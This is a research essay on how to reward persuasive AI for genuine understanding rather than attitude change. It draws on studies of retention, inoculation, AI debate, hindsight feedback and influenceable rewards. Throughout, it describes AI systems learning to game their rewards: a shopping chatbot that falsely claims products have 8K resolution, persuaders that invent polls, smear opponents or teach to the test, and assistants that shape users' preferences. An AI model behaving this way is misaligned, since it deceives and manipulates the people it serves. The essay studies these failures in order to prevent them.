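People tend to overestimate how well they understand things, so asking them whether they now understand would be less reliable than testing them, though far easier. In an experiment by Rozenblit and Keil, which *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes, participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They rated themselves lower after writing step-by-step explanations of four of them. This overestimate, called the illusion of explanatory depth, was larger for causal mechanisms than for facts, stories or procedures, and the way a charge reduces traffic is a causal mechanism. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that the illusion may grow when people feel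 they know whatever a search engine or an AI could easily tell them.

Nguyen suggests that because people can't investigate every question to the end, they treat confusion as a sign to keep thinking and clarity as a sign that they have thought enough. Someone who can produce the feeling of clarity can therefore get people to stop thinking before they find the flaws in a claim. Manipulators have an advantage over honest teachers here because they can make a false account as tidy as they like. Nguyen presents this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work. If it is right, a system rewarded for self-rated understanding would tend to learn to produce the feeling of clarity in the same way, even if nobody intended it.

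Fluent explanation isn't proof of understanding either. Nguyen gives the example of a conspiracy theory that makes the whole world easy to explain. Its believers can give reasons for their view and apply it to a new event within seconds, so they would do well on the first two questions in the resident's test if graded only on confidence and coherence. They would struggle with the third, because believers in a well-built theory of this kind treat contrary evidence as part of the plot. Graders therefore have to check the answers against what is known about the world.

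Self-ratings of understanding can still serve as a warning. A developer could ask the resident to rate their understanding after the conversation, write an explanation, and then rate their understanding again. If the rating drops further than it does among people who only read a fact sheet, the system has probably been raising people's confidence more than their understanding.

### From algebra to a congestion charge

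The tutoring designs need changes before they can train a persuader. A student can work out the value of m² − 2m from the problem itself, but guided questioning cannot lead the resident to last year's traffic counts in another city. The system has to supply that evidence, so a no-handover gate for persuasion should allow it to do so and forbid giving away the inference that the test will ask for, such as how poor public transport would affect the result.

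Developers can't stop people from remembering the system's words during a test. They can close the transcript and wait a week before testing, but this takes time and some participants drop out. They also can't ask one person the same question 16 times, as they can with a simulated student, so a single person's score will be much noisier.

Writing the answer key is harder still. Macina and colleagues had a language model write each new problem with an answer, then solve it again from scratch, and kept the problem only if the two answers matched. Agreement between two attempts by one model would be poor evidence of what a charge would do in a city with few buses. Developers could use real cities where the outcome is known and the resident is unlikely to have heard of it, but there aren't many such cities.

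As with an accuracy reward, a system could teach only one side of the question, for example by never mentioning people who work night shifts and have no bus home. The resident would still do well on every question about the side it taught. To prevent this, developers can have informed supporters and opponents each write half of the test, and reward the lower of the two scores. A resident who gets 90% on one half and 10% on the other averages 50%, the same as someone who gets 50% on both, but the lower scores are 10% and 50%. (Whether the resident's belief survives a direct argument from the other side needs a separate test.)

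Teaching to the test is the equivalent problem within a single topic. The math pairs keep the same solution structure, so a student can pass by learning a recipe. If the graders often ask about public transport, a persuader will learn to coach residents to give one good sentence about buses. Developers can keep some kinds of question out of training and check whether residents do nearly as well on those as on the rest. A large gap means that the system has been teaching to the test. Once developers use the held-out questions to adjust the reward, they need new ones.

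Simulated listeners are a poor way to measure understanding. In Macina and colleagues' experiments, tutors that gave away the answer in 83% to 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 or 0.14, compared with 0.19 to 0.29 for competent tutors. During development, some tutors were rewarded for empty turns while the student improved without help. Others told the student the answer and had the student repeat it, which put the answer in the part of the conversation that stayed visible. A model playing the resident was probably trained on text about congestion charges, so a conversation may only prompt it to use information it already has. Developers can measure this effect by giving the same simulated listener a conversation with no useful content, then subtract the resulting gain.

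Human listeners can also leave before the conversation ends. In the British trial, supervising tutors edited the AI's messages most often to keep its questioning from exasperating the student, which accounted for 44.3% of the edits. A resident who wanted a quick answer about the charge has less reason to stay than a child in a classroom. If developers test only the people who finish, the system can raise its average score by wearing out slow learners until they quit. Developers need to follow up with everyone who started, including those who left after two questions.

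## Testing beliefs against counterargument

In a test of understanding, the resident explains and applies a belief without facing counterarguments. Developers can go further by presenting the resident with a case against the belief and measuring how much of the belief remains.

The idea behind this test goes back at least to Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates points out that a man with a correct opinion about the road to Larissa guides travelers as well as a man who knows the way. But Socrates says that correct opinions tend not to last unless their holder has worked out why they are true. He compares them to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless someone tied them down. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) adds that people must know the case against their opinions. Someone who can't answer the opposing reasons, or has never heard them, "has no ground for preferring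 either opinion".

Mill also gives developers a reason not to reward beliefs simply for lasting. People can hold a true belief as a prejudice that no argument could shift, which Mill calls superstition, not knowledge. Dogma persists at least as well as knowledge. A better target is a belief that survives weak counterarguments and yields to sound ones.

### Retention after weak and strong replies

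Retention is the share of a belief change that remains after a counterargument or a delay:

retention = (b₂ − b₀) / (b₁ − b₀),

where b₀ is the belief before the conversation, b₁ the belief after it, and b₂ the belief after the counterargument or delay.

Suppose a conversation moves the resident from 50% to 70% on whether the charge will cut traffic by at least 10%. Someone then replies that a cousin in another city still saw busy roads in the week its charge began. This is weak evidence, and the resident drops to 68%. A much stronger reply would be that the city has just exempted taxis and delivery vans, which make up a third of the traffic in the center. A resident who hears that reply instead drops to 55%. An entrenched listener barely reacts to either:

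| | Resident | Entrenched listener |
|---|---|---|
| Belief after the conversation | 70% | 70% |
| Belief after the weak reply | 68% | 68% |
| Belief after the strong reply | 55% | 67% |
| Retention after the weak reply | 90% | 90% |
| Retention after the strong reply | 25% | 85% |
| Gap between the two retention figures | 65 points | 5 points |

A developer who rewarded average retention would favor the conversation that produced the entrenched listener, by 87.5% to 57.5%. Rewarding the gap between the two replies would favor the other conversation. It would also give the developer no reason to produce a listener who gives way to everyone, since someone who drops to 55% after either reply has a gap of zero.

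Researchers have tried a similar target on language models as listeners, training them both to resist misleading arguments and to accept good ones (*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, 2024). Models trained only to resist became worse at accepting corrections, and models trained only to accept became easier to mislead. Only the combined training consistently improved both. However, this training changed the listener itself, while a persuasive AI would have to produce the same balance in someone else.

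A bigger gap isn't always better, so the measure needs adjusting before it can serve as a reward. If the strong reply sent the resident down to 20%, retention would be −150% and the gap would be 240 points, so a system rewarded for the largest gap would learn to make listeners overreact. Developers can avoid this by having someone grade how far each reply should move a reasonable listener. At 70%, the odds that the charge will work are 7 to 3. Evidence that is 1.1 times as likely if the charge fails as if it works divides those odds by 1.1, which gives 68%. A ratio of 1.9 gives 55%. The system then loses reward for any difference between the listener's belief and the graded figure, in either direction.

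Retention is also unstable when the original change is small. If the conversation moved the resident by only two points, a one-point error on the survey would change retention by 50 percentage points. Measuring the difference in points of belief avoids dividing by the small original change. By that measure, the resident ends up 13 points lower after the strong reply than after the weak one, and the entrenched listener ends up 1 point lower.

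A person who has heard one reply can't hear the other afresh, so developers can pick one at random for each listener. They then add retention to the reward if the reply was weak and subtract it if the reply was strong. Over many conversations, this adds an average of half the gap between retention after weak replies and retention after strong ones, or 0.325 for listeners like the resident and 0.025 for entrenched ones.

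### Grading the replies

This approach depends on someone judging which replies are strong. Developers can't measure strength by how many minds a reply changes, because that would make attitude change the standard again. A forged document would then count as a strong reply if people believed it. The grader has to assess whether the reply is true and how much it bears on the forecast.

Language models may not grade this reliably, because two reasonable-looking ways of grading arguments can give different answers. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, recorded which side four models took on 145 subjective questions, then had them argue both sides. The models persuaded a judge model more often when they argued for the side they had taken, but a different model, comparing the arguments in pairs, rated those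 for the opposite side as better, especially in clarity and relevance.

The grade also depends on what the listener has already heard. If the system told the resident about the exempt taxis and vans, and the resident reached 70% with that in mind, hearing about them again shouldn't lower the forecast. A grader who ignored this would penalize the system for its honesty and reward one that withheld the best objection. But a grader who reads the whole conversation may be persuaded by it. One solution is to have someone else list the facts and objections that came up, and show the grader only that list. Another is to build the strong replies from evidence that the system never had.

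### What a delay of ten months measures

Surveying people again some months later is simpler than arguing with them, since it needs no graded replies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the longest follow-up of persuasive AI so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They had AI systems and people compete to persuade others by text on ten British policy questions, and compared the results with those of a chat about a non-political topic.

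| Human persuaders | Effect on attitudes (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. They matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to about 50 words per message and imposed a 92-second wait, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. In a separate experiment, the AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21.3% of a £1 bonus, compared with 6.6% for canvassers who knew the charity well.

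In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 people from the attitude experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations, whereas the 2025 study had followed people for one month. Among these 2,782 people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. That left 14% of the AI's effect and 5% of the humans'. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

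Hackenburg and colleagues had some reason to expect the AI's effect to fade faster than that of the human persuaders. Its long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to think of objections, and attitudes people form without much scrutiny tend to be less durable. But the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. That doesn't mean its arguments were sounder. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people were hardly more likely to suspect a persuader of lying when more of its claims were false, so some of the beliefs that lasted ten months may have been wrong.

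A delay and a counterargument can produce the same retention rate for different reasons. Suppose the resident is back down to 55% after six months. Retention is 25%, as it was after the strong reply, but the resident may just have forgotten the traffic figures. If a reminder restores the 70%, forgetting caused the drop. Conversely, a belief may last for years because nobody challenges it. In the conspiracy experiments, a debunking conversation reversed beliefs an AI had just created, which shows how quickly a new belief can change once someone answers the claims behind it.

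The facts can also change during a long delay. If the city publishes disappointing traffic counts in the meantime, a resident who still says 70% has probably missed or ignored them. A lasting effect of 1.9 points is too small to detect in any one person, so a developer could use it to choose between finished systems but not to reward a single conversation.

### Inoculation

Since around 1960, psychologists have studied how to make beliefs withstand attack. William McGuire compared people who have never heard a belief challenged to people raised in a germ-free environment. He suggested that a weakened challenge might prepare them for a strong one, as inoculation prepares people for a disease.

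McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, tested this on 168 students at the University of Illinois. The beliefs were health truisms that almost everyone accepted, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal. Some students read arguments supporting the belief, some read objections along with refutations of them, and some read both. They then read a strong attack, which used either the objections they had seen refuted or new ones. These are the average beliefs on a 15-point scale when the defense came before the attack:

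| Defense | No attack | Attack with refuted objections | Attack with new objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.44 | not applicable | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments | 13.48 | not applicable | 10.54 |
| Refuted objections | 11.30 | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 12.62 | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Supporting arguments raised belief the most before any attack, so a reward for immediate attitude change would have favored them, but they gave no significant protection once the attack came. Refutations protected students almost completely against the objections they had seen refuted, but not at all against new ones. Only the combination of supporting arguments and refutations held up reasonably well against both. McGuire noted that two earlier experiments, with a gap of two days or a week before the attack, had also found protection against new objections. He suggested that people need time to find their own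 support for a belief.

The result is a reason for developers not to reuse the same counterarguments. A system could prepare the resident for the dozen replies in the developer's collection but not for a new one.

McGuire's experiment measured how much students resisted counterarguments, whether or not they were right to resist. He told them afterward that he had written the messages without necessarily respecting the evidence. One of the truisms was that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to check for tuberculosis, which doctors no longer recommend. A student who gave up that belief after hearing a good objection was reasoning better than one who kept it.

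More recent work applies inoculation to misinformation. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. In one, a misleading petition lowered people's estimates of how many scientists agree that humans are warming the climate from 84% to 80%. Among people who first read a message explaining the deception, the estimate rose from 85% to 92%. The benefit was 0.74 standard deviations immediately, 0.38 after eight days and 0.28 after 29 days. The best predictor of how long it lasted was how much of the message people remembered, so a delayed test of resistance is partly a memory test.

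It is less clear whether inoculation makes people more discerning or only more suspicious. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a combined analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people, in which inoculation improved discernment without spreading general distrust. It also cites five studies in which people learned to spot emotional manipulation but became no better at telling true from false unless they were also prompted to think about accuracy. *Re-examining the bad news game* found that playing a popular inoculation game didn't help people in India separate true headlines from false ones. *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* (Wang, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reported weak results in a setting closer to everyday browsing. Researchers can't distinguish discernment from suspicion by testing people with only false headlines or only weak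 replies, and the mix of claims in an accuracy reward matters for the same reason.

### Debate while the belief is forming

A developer can let the listener hear both sides during the conversation instead of challenging a belief afterward. In AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers developed the method mainly to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do, and the judge is in much the same position as the resident. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise.

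In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers that could cite sources. They could question the advisers between rounds. The researchers analyzed 448 sessions with one adviser and 448 with two.

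*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The study split 507 participants across five conditions, and about half began with a false general belief about their topic. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each limited to three turns of 100 words.

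| Listeners | Correct before and after one adviser | Correct before and after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues: everyone | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Mainstream views | 63.4% → 55.9% | 64.2% → 71.1% |
| Skeptical views | 59.3% → 64.3% | 62.0% → 69.0% |
| Carro and colleagues: everyone | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Debate improved accuracy in both trials and a single adviser didn't, although debate's advantage was not statistically significant among skeptics in the COVID-19 trial. The debate group in the 2026 trial also started ten points lower than the one-adviser group, so it had more room to improve.

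The COVID-19 trial comes close to directly measuring the gap between how often right and wrong answers survive a counterargument. With one adviser, people who began with the right answer and heard a case for the wrong one kept their answer 49.3% of the time. People who began with the wrong answer and heard a case for the right one kept theirs 25.3% of the time, a difference of only 24 percentage points. Among people with mainstream views, debate made switching from a correct answer to a wrong one less common. It happened in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of one-adviser sessions. Confidence was also better calibrated after debates, with a Brier loss of 0.231, than after one-adviser sessions, where the loss was 0.335, worse than always answering 50%.

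Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to a related question that the debaters hadn't discussed. Accuracy on that question was 58.4%, almost the same as on the debated one, but with so few people this could have been chance. Combining several people's answers by a vote weighted by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Having them discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

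Language models made much less dependable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about using debate to label rewards, but a judge can label rewards well without revising its beliefs as a person would. Simulated listeners also differ in how long their changes in stance last. In *Persuasion Propagation* (2026), which checked models' stances again after eight unrelated exchanges, a Llama model showed the most lasting changes when nobody had tried to persuade it. Training a persuader on that model's retention would therefore reward something other than persuasion.

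Adding an opponent doesn't by itself change what a debater is trained to do. If the reward goes to whoever wins the judge over, each debater is still trained to produce attitude change, and the hope is that the other will expose any false claims. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which this kind of training improved a judging model's accuracy in mathematics while the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The 2025 study of AI debaters found that when debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage. Having both write at the same time removes that advantage.

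### Discredited opponents and feeble challengers

A system rewarded for retention could discredit the other side before people hear its arguments. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) shows that a few sentences can be enough. Some of its 3,208 participants received a short warning that AI models can have motives beyond accuracy and may present one side of an issue. The warning cut the effect of a later conversation with a persuasive AI by 48%. Telling people which side the AI would take worked no better than the general warning. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people in Britain, also found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced persuasion.

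Those warnings were true, and they protected people from an AI with an agenda. But a persuader could use the same method against anyone, for instance by telling the resident that the car industry pays all critics of the charge. Suppose this halves the effect of every reply. The resident then drops only to 69% after the weak reply and 62.5% after the strong one. Average retention rises from 57.5% to 78.75%, while the gap shrinks from 65 points to 32.5. Rewarding retention would therefore encourage the smear, while rewarding the gap would discourage it. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether their warning also makes people resist accurate information. A developer would need to know this before allowing a system to give such a warning.

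The gap offers no protection if the supposedly strong replies are poor, because a sensible listener should ignore them and the system then earns its reward only from listeners who overreact. Mill foresaw a version of this problem and wanted people to hear opposing arguments from "persons who actually believe them", not only from their own teachers. For the congestion charge, informed opponents should write the strong replies, and neither the system nor its operator should influence which ones the resident hears. The replies should include full-strength versions of any objection the system claims to have answered, since McGuire's refutations protected students against strong forms of the objections they covered. Weak and strong replies should also be similar in length and style. Otherwise, a system could teach people to give way whenever they see a statistic.

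A persuader can also tie the belief to a group the listener belongs to. If it tells the resident that people who care about children's health support the charge, lowering the forecast may feel like letting those people down. Developers can test for this by giving different listeners the same strong counterargument but attributing it to different sources. If residents lower their forecast to 55% when a fellow supporter mentions the exempt taxis and vans, but only to 67% when a motorists' group does, they are responding to the speaker more than to the evidence.

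## Asking people afterward whether they approve

People may object to how they were persuaded even if the resulting belief is accurate and survives a strong counterargument. Suppose the AI moved the resident to 70% partly by saying that most of the neighbors had come to support the charge, when nobody had asked them. The resident may learn this a month later and feel used, whatever happens to the traffic. A test of the belief alone would miss that complaint.

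With reflective endorsement, the training target is whether the resident approves later, after full disclosure. This doesn't require a known correct answer, so developers can use it for the question of whether the city should adopt the charge as well as for the traffic forecast.

### What to disclose and when to ask

Right after a conversation, people can judge little except how it felt, and in one of the conspiracy experiments they rated arguments promoting a conspiracy theory above arguments debunking one. Waiting gives consequences time to appear, but people forget the conversation. Most of the AI's effect in the British policy conversations had faded within ten months, so many people surveyed then would be judging a change of mind they no longer had. A transcript would remind them of the conversation, but rereading it may persuade them again.

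Approval also depends on what the person knows. Developers have at least four things to disclose:

| Disclosure | What the resident might read |
|---|---|
| The aim | The operator wanted you to support the charge. |
| The training target | Training favored whatever led people to approve of the conversation later. |
| Omitted evidence | The AI had a study of a city where traffic returned after two years, and did not mention it. |
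| False claims | The AI said most of your neighbors had changed their minds. Nobody had asked them. |

Disclosing the training target is awkward when that target is later approval, because an honest developer has to tell residents that the system was trained to win the approval they are about to give. Some residents will find this off-putting, but a developer who leaves it out to protect the approval score no longer has informed approval.

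Disclosure can also change the belief. In the conspiracy experiments, a warning and a point-by-point rebuttal left people believing less than they had at the start. Developers therefore need to record the belief before and after the disclosure. Someone with no stake in the score should write the disclosure, since an accusing tone would lower any system's rating and a soothing one would raise it.

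The wording of the question matters as much. Nearly everyone who still thinks the charge will cut traffic will say yes to "Are you glad you now think the charge will cut traffic?", because people take their own beliefs to be true. The same person can say no to "Was it acceptable for the AI to change your mind in this way?", so the reward should depend on answers to this second question. The most informative answers come from people who have since dropped the belief. A resident who says "I no longer agree, but it was a fair conversation" can't be approving of the method just because they like the conclusion.

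If the persuader itself asks people whether they approve, training will optimize the wording and timing of the question to get approval. People may also be too polite to criticize the persuader directly. An outside surveyor who doesn't know which system each person talked to avoids these problems.

A developer could turn the answers into a reward by giving 1 for approval, −1 for disapproval and 0 when the person's mind didn't change. Without the zero, a system could get the maximum reward for a pleasant conversation that didn't change the person's mind.

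### Feedback after the purchase

The closest thing to a working version comes from shopping advice. In *RLHS* (Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots on feedback from simulated customers who had already learned how their decisions turned out.

The method rests on a distinction between two ways of valuing a conversation. Both average the outcomes a customer might face, but they use different probabilities:

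foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ p(s) × U(s)

Here *s* is a possible state of the world, and U(s) is what the customer gets in that state, given what they decide to do. The probability b(s) is how likely the customer thinks *s* is after the conversation. The probability p(s) comes from a world model, a separate predictor that isn't given the conversation, so the chatbot can change *b* by talking but not *p*.

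Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and there is a 10% chance that the one on offer has it. Buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. If a chatbot convinces the customer that the chance is 90%, the customer buys the television, which gives a foresight value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and a hindsight value of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. An honest chatbot leaves the customer's estimate at 10%, so the customer buys nothing and both values are zero. Training on foresight therefore favors the lie by 0.8, and training on hindsight favors honesty by the same amount.

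In the main experiment, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products, though some features were unspecified. The customer had to ask about them. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy and judged which of two conversations was better. It judged them straight away under ordinary feedback, but under hindsight feedback it first learned whether the product met the customer's requirement.

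Liang and colleagues scored true utility as zero for buying nothing and −1 for buying something unsuitable. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the score. These are the results for one small model, Llama-2-7B, with the customer's satisfaction also converted to a scale from −1 to 1:

| Feedback and training method | Satisfaction | True utility |
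|---|---|---|
| Immediate, learning from a fixed set of comparisons | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Immediate, learning from new attempts scored by a reward model | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight, learning from new attempts | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the chatbot's own model simulating the outcomes | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Under immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. In one example, a customer asked about 8K resolution, and the chatbot trained this way claimed that two of the products had it, while the one trained with hindsight correctly said that none did. The last row shows that a fairly crude simulator still removed most of the incentive to mislead, which matters for cost. A utility of 0.18 is not high, though some customers had no suitable product to choose.

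The researchers then ran the test on 200 people, using a different small model and the fixed-comparison method. Each person received a requirement, asked about features or prices, and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the chatbot after deciding, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could keep the product or return it, and their choices determined the regret rate.

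| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have found no meaningful difference between a chatbot that most buyers regretted trusting and one that most did not regret trusting. This is good evidence for asking people later, after telling them what happened. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because a purchase can show the buyer whether the chatbot was right in a way that a change of opinion may not.

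### Outcomes that do not speak for themselves

A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and buyers find out when they open the box. The experiment also fixed each customer's requirement in advance, so the chatbot could mislead people about the product but couldn't talk them out of wanting 8K.

A resident persuaded to support a congestion charge may never get clear evidence of whether they were right. The city may drop the plan. If it goes ahead and traffic falls by 4%, people can read that as a promising start or a failure, and the AI may have influenced which reading seems natural to the resident. It may also have changed how much the resident cares about quiet streets compared with the cost of driving, and no traffic count will show whether that change was a mistake. A simulator could describe a plausible year under the charge, but the resident would then be judging a forecast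 rather than actual results.

The theory behind RLHS has the same limit. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight comparisons between two systems approach the true comparison as people see more of the consequences. The error is at most

γ^(N+1) × D / (1 − γ),

where *N* is the number of periods observed, γ is the weight of each period relative to the one before, and *D* is the gap between the best and worst possible period. With monthly periods, a *D* of 1 and a γ of 0.9, this limit falls from 9 with no hindsight to about 1.1 after 20 months and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the person wants the same things at the end as at the start. If the conversation changed what the resident wants, waiting 50 months gives an accurate measurement of the wrong thing.

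### When the persuader also produces the approval

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens without that assumption. In their example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Training rewards the assistant for her future satisfaction, and the assistant learns that calming her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits does. Alice ends up eating badly but is sincerely satisfied, so a survey would record her approval.

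Their second example has numbers. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or leave him alone. Bob as he is now gives each exposure a score of −100. Bob the believer would give each one +100. Suppose the AI exposes him three times:

| Whose preferences supply the score | Total |
|---|---|
| Bob before the first exposure | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = +100 |
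| Bob at the end | +300 |

Asking Bob afterward corresponds to the last row. Carroll and colleagues say that this choice places no limit on how the AI may influence people, because it ignores the preferences Bob started with. The AI is rewarded even for a single exposure. They suggest that ordinary training on human feedback resembles this case, since people compare responses after reading them, and that flattery in language models may be one result.

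A reward built only from approval gives no basis for discounting the approval of a man whom an AI has turned into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can fit a different story in which the influence looks desirable. Suppose Bob hates opera, but three evenings of it would make him love it, and he would then be grateful. Approval before and after follows the same pattern in both stories, so the reward would treat them the same way.

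Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes ordinary desires from desires about which desires to act on. A reluctant addict wants the drug but wishes not to act on that desire, while a willing addict is content to act on it. On this hierarchical account, a desire is a person's own when they endorse being moved by it. Asking for later approval applies a similar test to beliefs. The standard objection is that a skilled manipulator could install both the desire and the endorsement. Frankfurt accepted this, holding that it doesn't matter how people come to identify with what moves them. Someone designing a reward does have to consider how the endorsement arises, because training will reinforce whatever produces it.

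John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) argues, roughly, that a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist the process that formed it, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to that process. Their reflection must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception and free of influences that inhibit reflection. This supports telling people fully how the system persuaded them, then asking whether they approve of the method. It also gives a reason to disregard people's approval if the system has damaged their ability to reflect.

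That condition is hard to check with a survey, since a person whose judgment was damaged may still feel clear-headed. A partial check is to show persuaded residents a transcript in which a different AI, discussing another subject, invents a poll of the neighbors. If they tolerate this more than similar residents who never talked to the system, the system has probably shifted their standards. The check would miss residents who still object to invented polls in general but now excuse them for the sake of clean air.

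Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein ran into a related problem in *Nudge* (2008), which recommends arranging choices so that people end up better off "as judged by themselves". That standard works well for someone with a settled goal, such as a driver who wants the quickest route, but less well when the arrangement forms the preference. Sunstein later acknowledged that in such cases the standard may allow more than one answer, because people could approve of whichever option the nudge led them to.

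To test this, developers can train one system to argue for the charge and another to argue against it, then randomly assign residents with no firm view to one or the other. If 85% of each group approve afterward, their approval is no evidence about which position residents should hold. It may still be evidence about whether the two systems used acceptable methods.

### Earlier selves, outsiders and opponents

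If people's approval after being persuaded is suspect, a developer could instead describe the planned conversation to them beforehand and record what they think of it. The AI has not yet influenced them, so it can't have produced their opinion.

The drawback of serving people's initial preferences is that they can't grow out of their starting views. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the AI first asks, the best policy by his initial preferences is to keep showing them to him, and to bring him back if he starts to drift away. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and also give the example of a therapy chatbot that encourages a user's unhealthy patterns of thought because the user endorsed them at the start. Serving initial preferences can also lead to unwelcome change. In a case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but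 he would hate the life once he had it. An AI serving his initial preferences would push him into that life and keep him there.

The earlier self also hasn't heard the evidence. A resident who wants to keep the forecast at 50% might welcome the traffic studies after reading them. It makes more sense to ask in advance about methods, such as whether the AI may tell moving true stories or keep arguing after the resident says no. People can answer those questions without knowing what the AI will argue for, though they may not foresee a method that emerges in training.

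An informed third party can judge methods that nobody foresaw by reading the transcript and the disclosures, then saying whether they would accept the same treatment. A suitable judge would be a resident with a similar background who never talked to the AI. This resembles another option that Carroll and colleagues analyze, which is to score influence by the preferences people would have had without the system. The weakness of this standard is that it makes no allowance for improving people's views. If most residents have never thought about people who work night shifts, a judge chosen from among them may see no fault in a conversation that ignores those workers, or may resent one that dwells on them.

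Outsiders also don't know what the resident asked for or could tolerate. Someone who enjoys a hard argument may approve of a conversation that looks like bullying in the transcript. And once the third party's verdict becomes the reward, the model is trained to produce transcripts that persuade third parties. RLHS avoids the equivalent problem by hiding the conversation from the model that predicts outcomes, but someone judging the persuader's methods has to read the conversation. Developers can at least have an independent checker mark false claims and omissions before the judge sees it.

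The third repair is to let the resident hear the other side before asking whether they approve. This tests whether their approval depended on not having heard a competent opponent. It has the same weaknesses as counterargument tests, because the system may have discredited the opponent in advance, and the opponent is a second persuader who will also influence the answer. A resident who has just heard a forceful case against the charge may condemn a conversation that argued for it fairly. Developers can reduce the opponent's influence by waiting some days after the reply before asking, and by having the opponent argue about the charge without commenting on the AI's conduct.

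A developer could demand all of these approvals at once. Carroll and colleagues examine a strict version, in which the system must be at least as good as no system according to every set of preferences the person might come to have. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because his present self and the believer disagree about everything else. They compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences count and found that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be much use. They remain cautiously optimistic, noting that people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

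### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, already uses predicted objections as a guide. Its rule of thumb is that if Claude is trying to influence someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects the person would be upset to learn about, this is "a red flag for manipulation". The document defines deception in similar terms, as trying to create false beliefs that people haven't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. Its ban on deception includes false impressions created by selective emphasis or technically true statements, which a rule against false claims alone would miss.

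Anthropic's rule can affect training as well as conversation. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to help construct training data, including rankings of possible responses. If Claude applies the rule when ranking responses, its estimate of what would upset people replaces their own answers. This avoids waiting for a survey, but the rankings are then only as reliable as the estimate.

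OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists human agency among those values, described as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that says the model should consider how users might respond to relevant information or a chance to think. For example, the model can point out that someone about to send an angry email might regret it. But the model should not treat its guess about where that reflection would lead as the user's decision.

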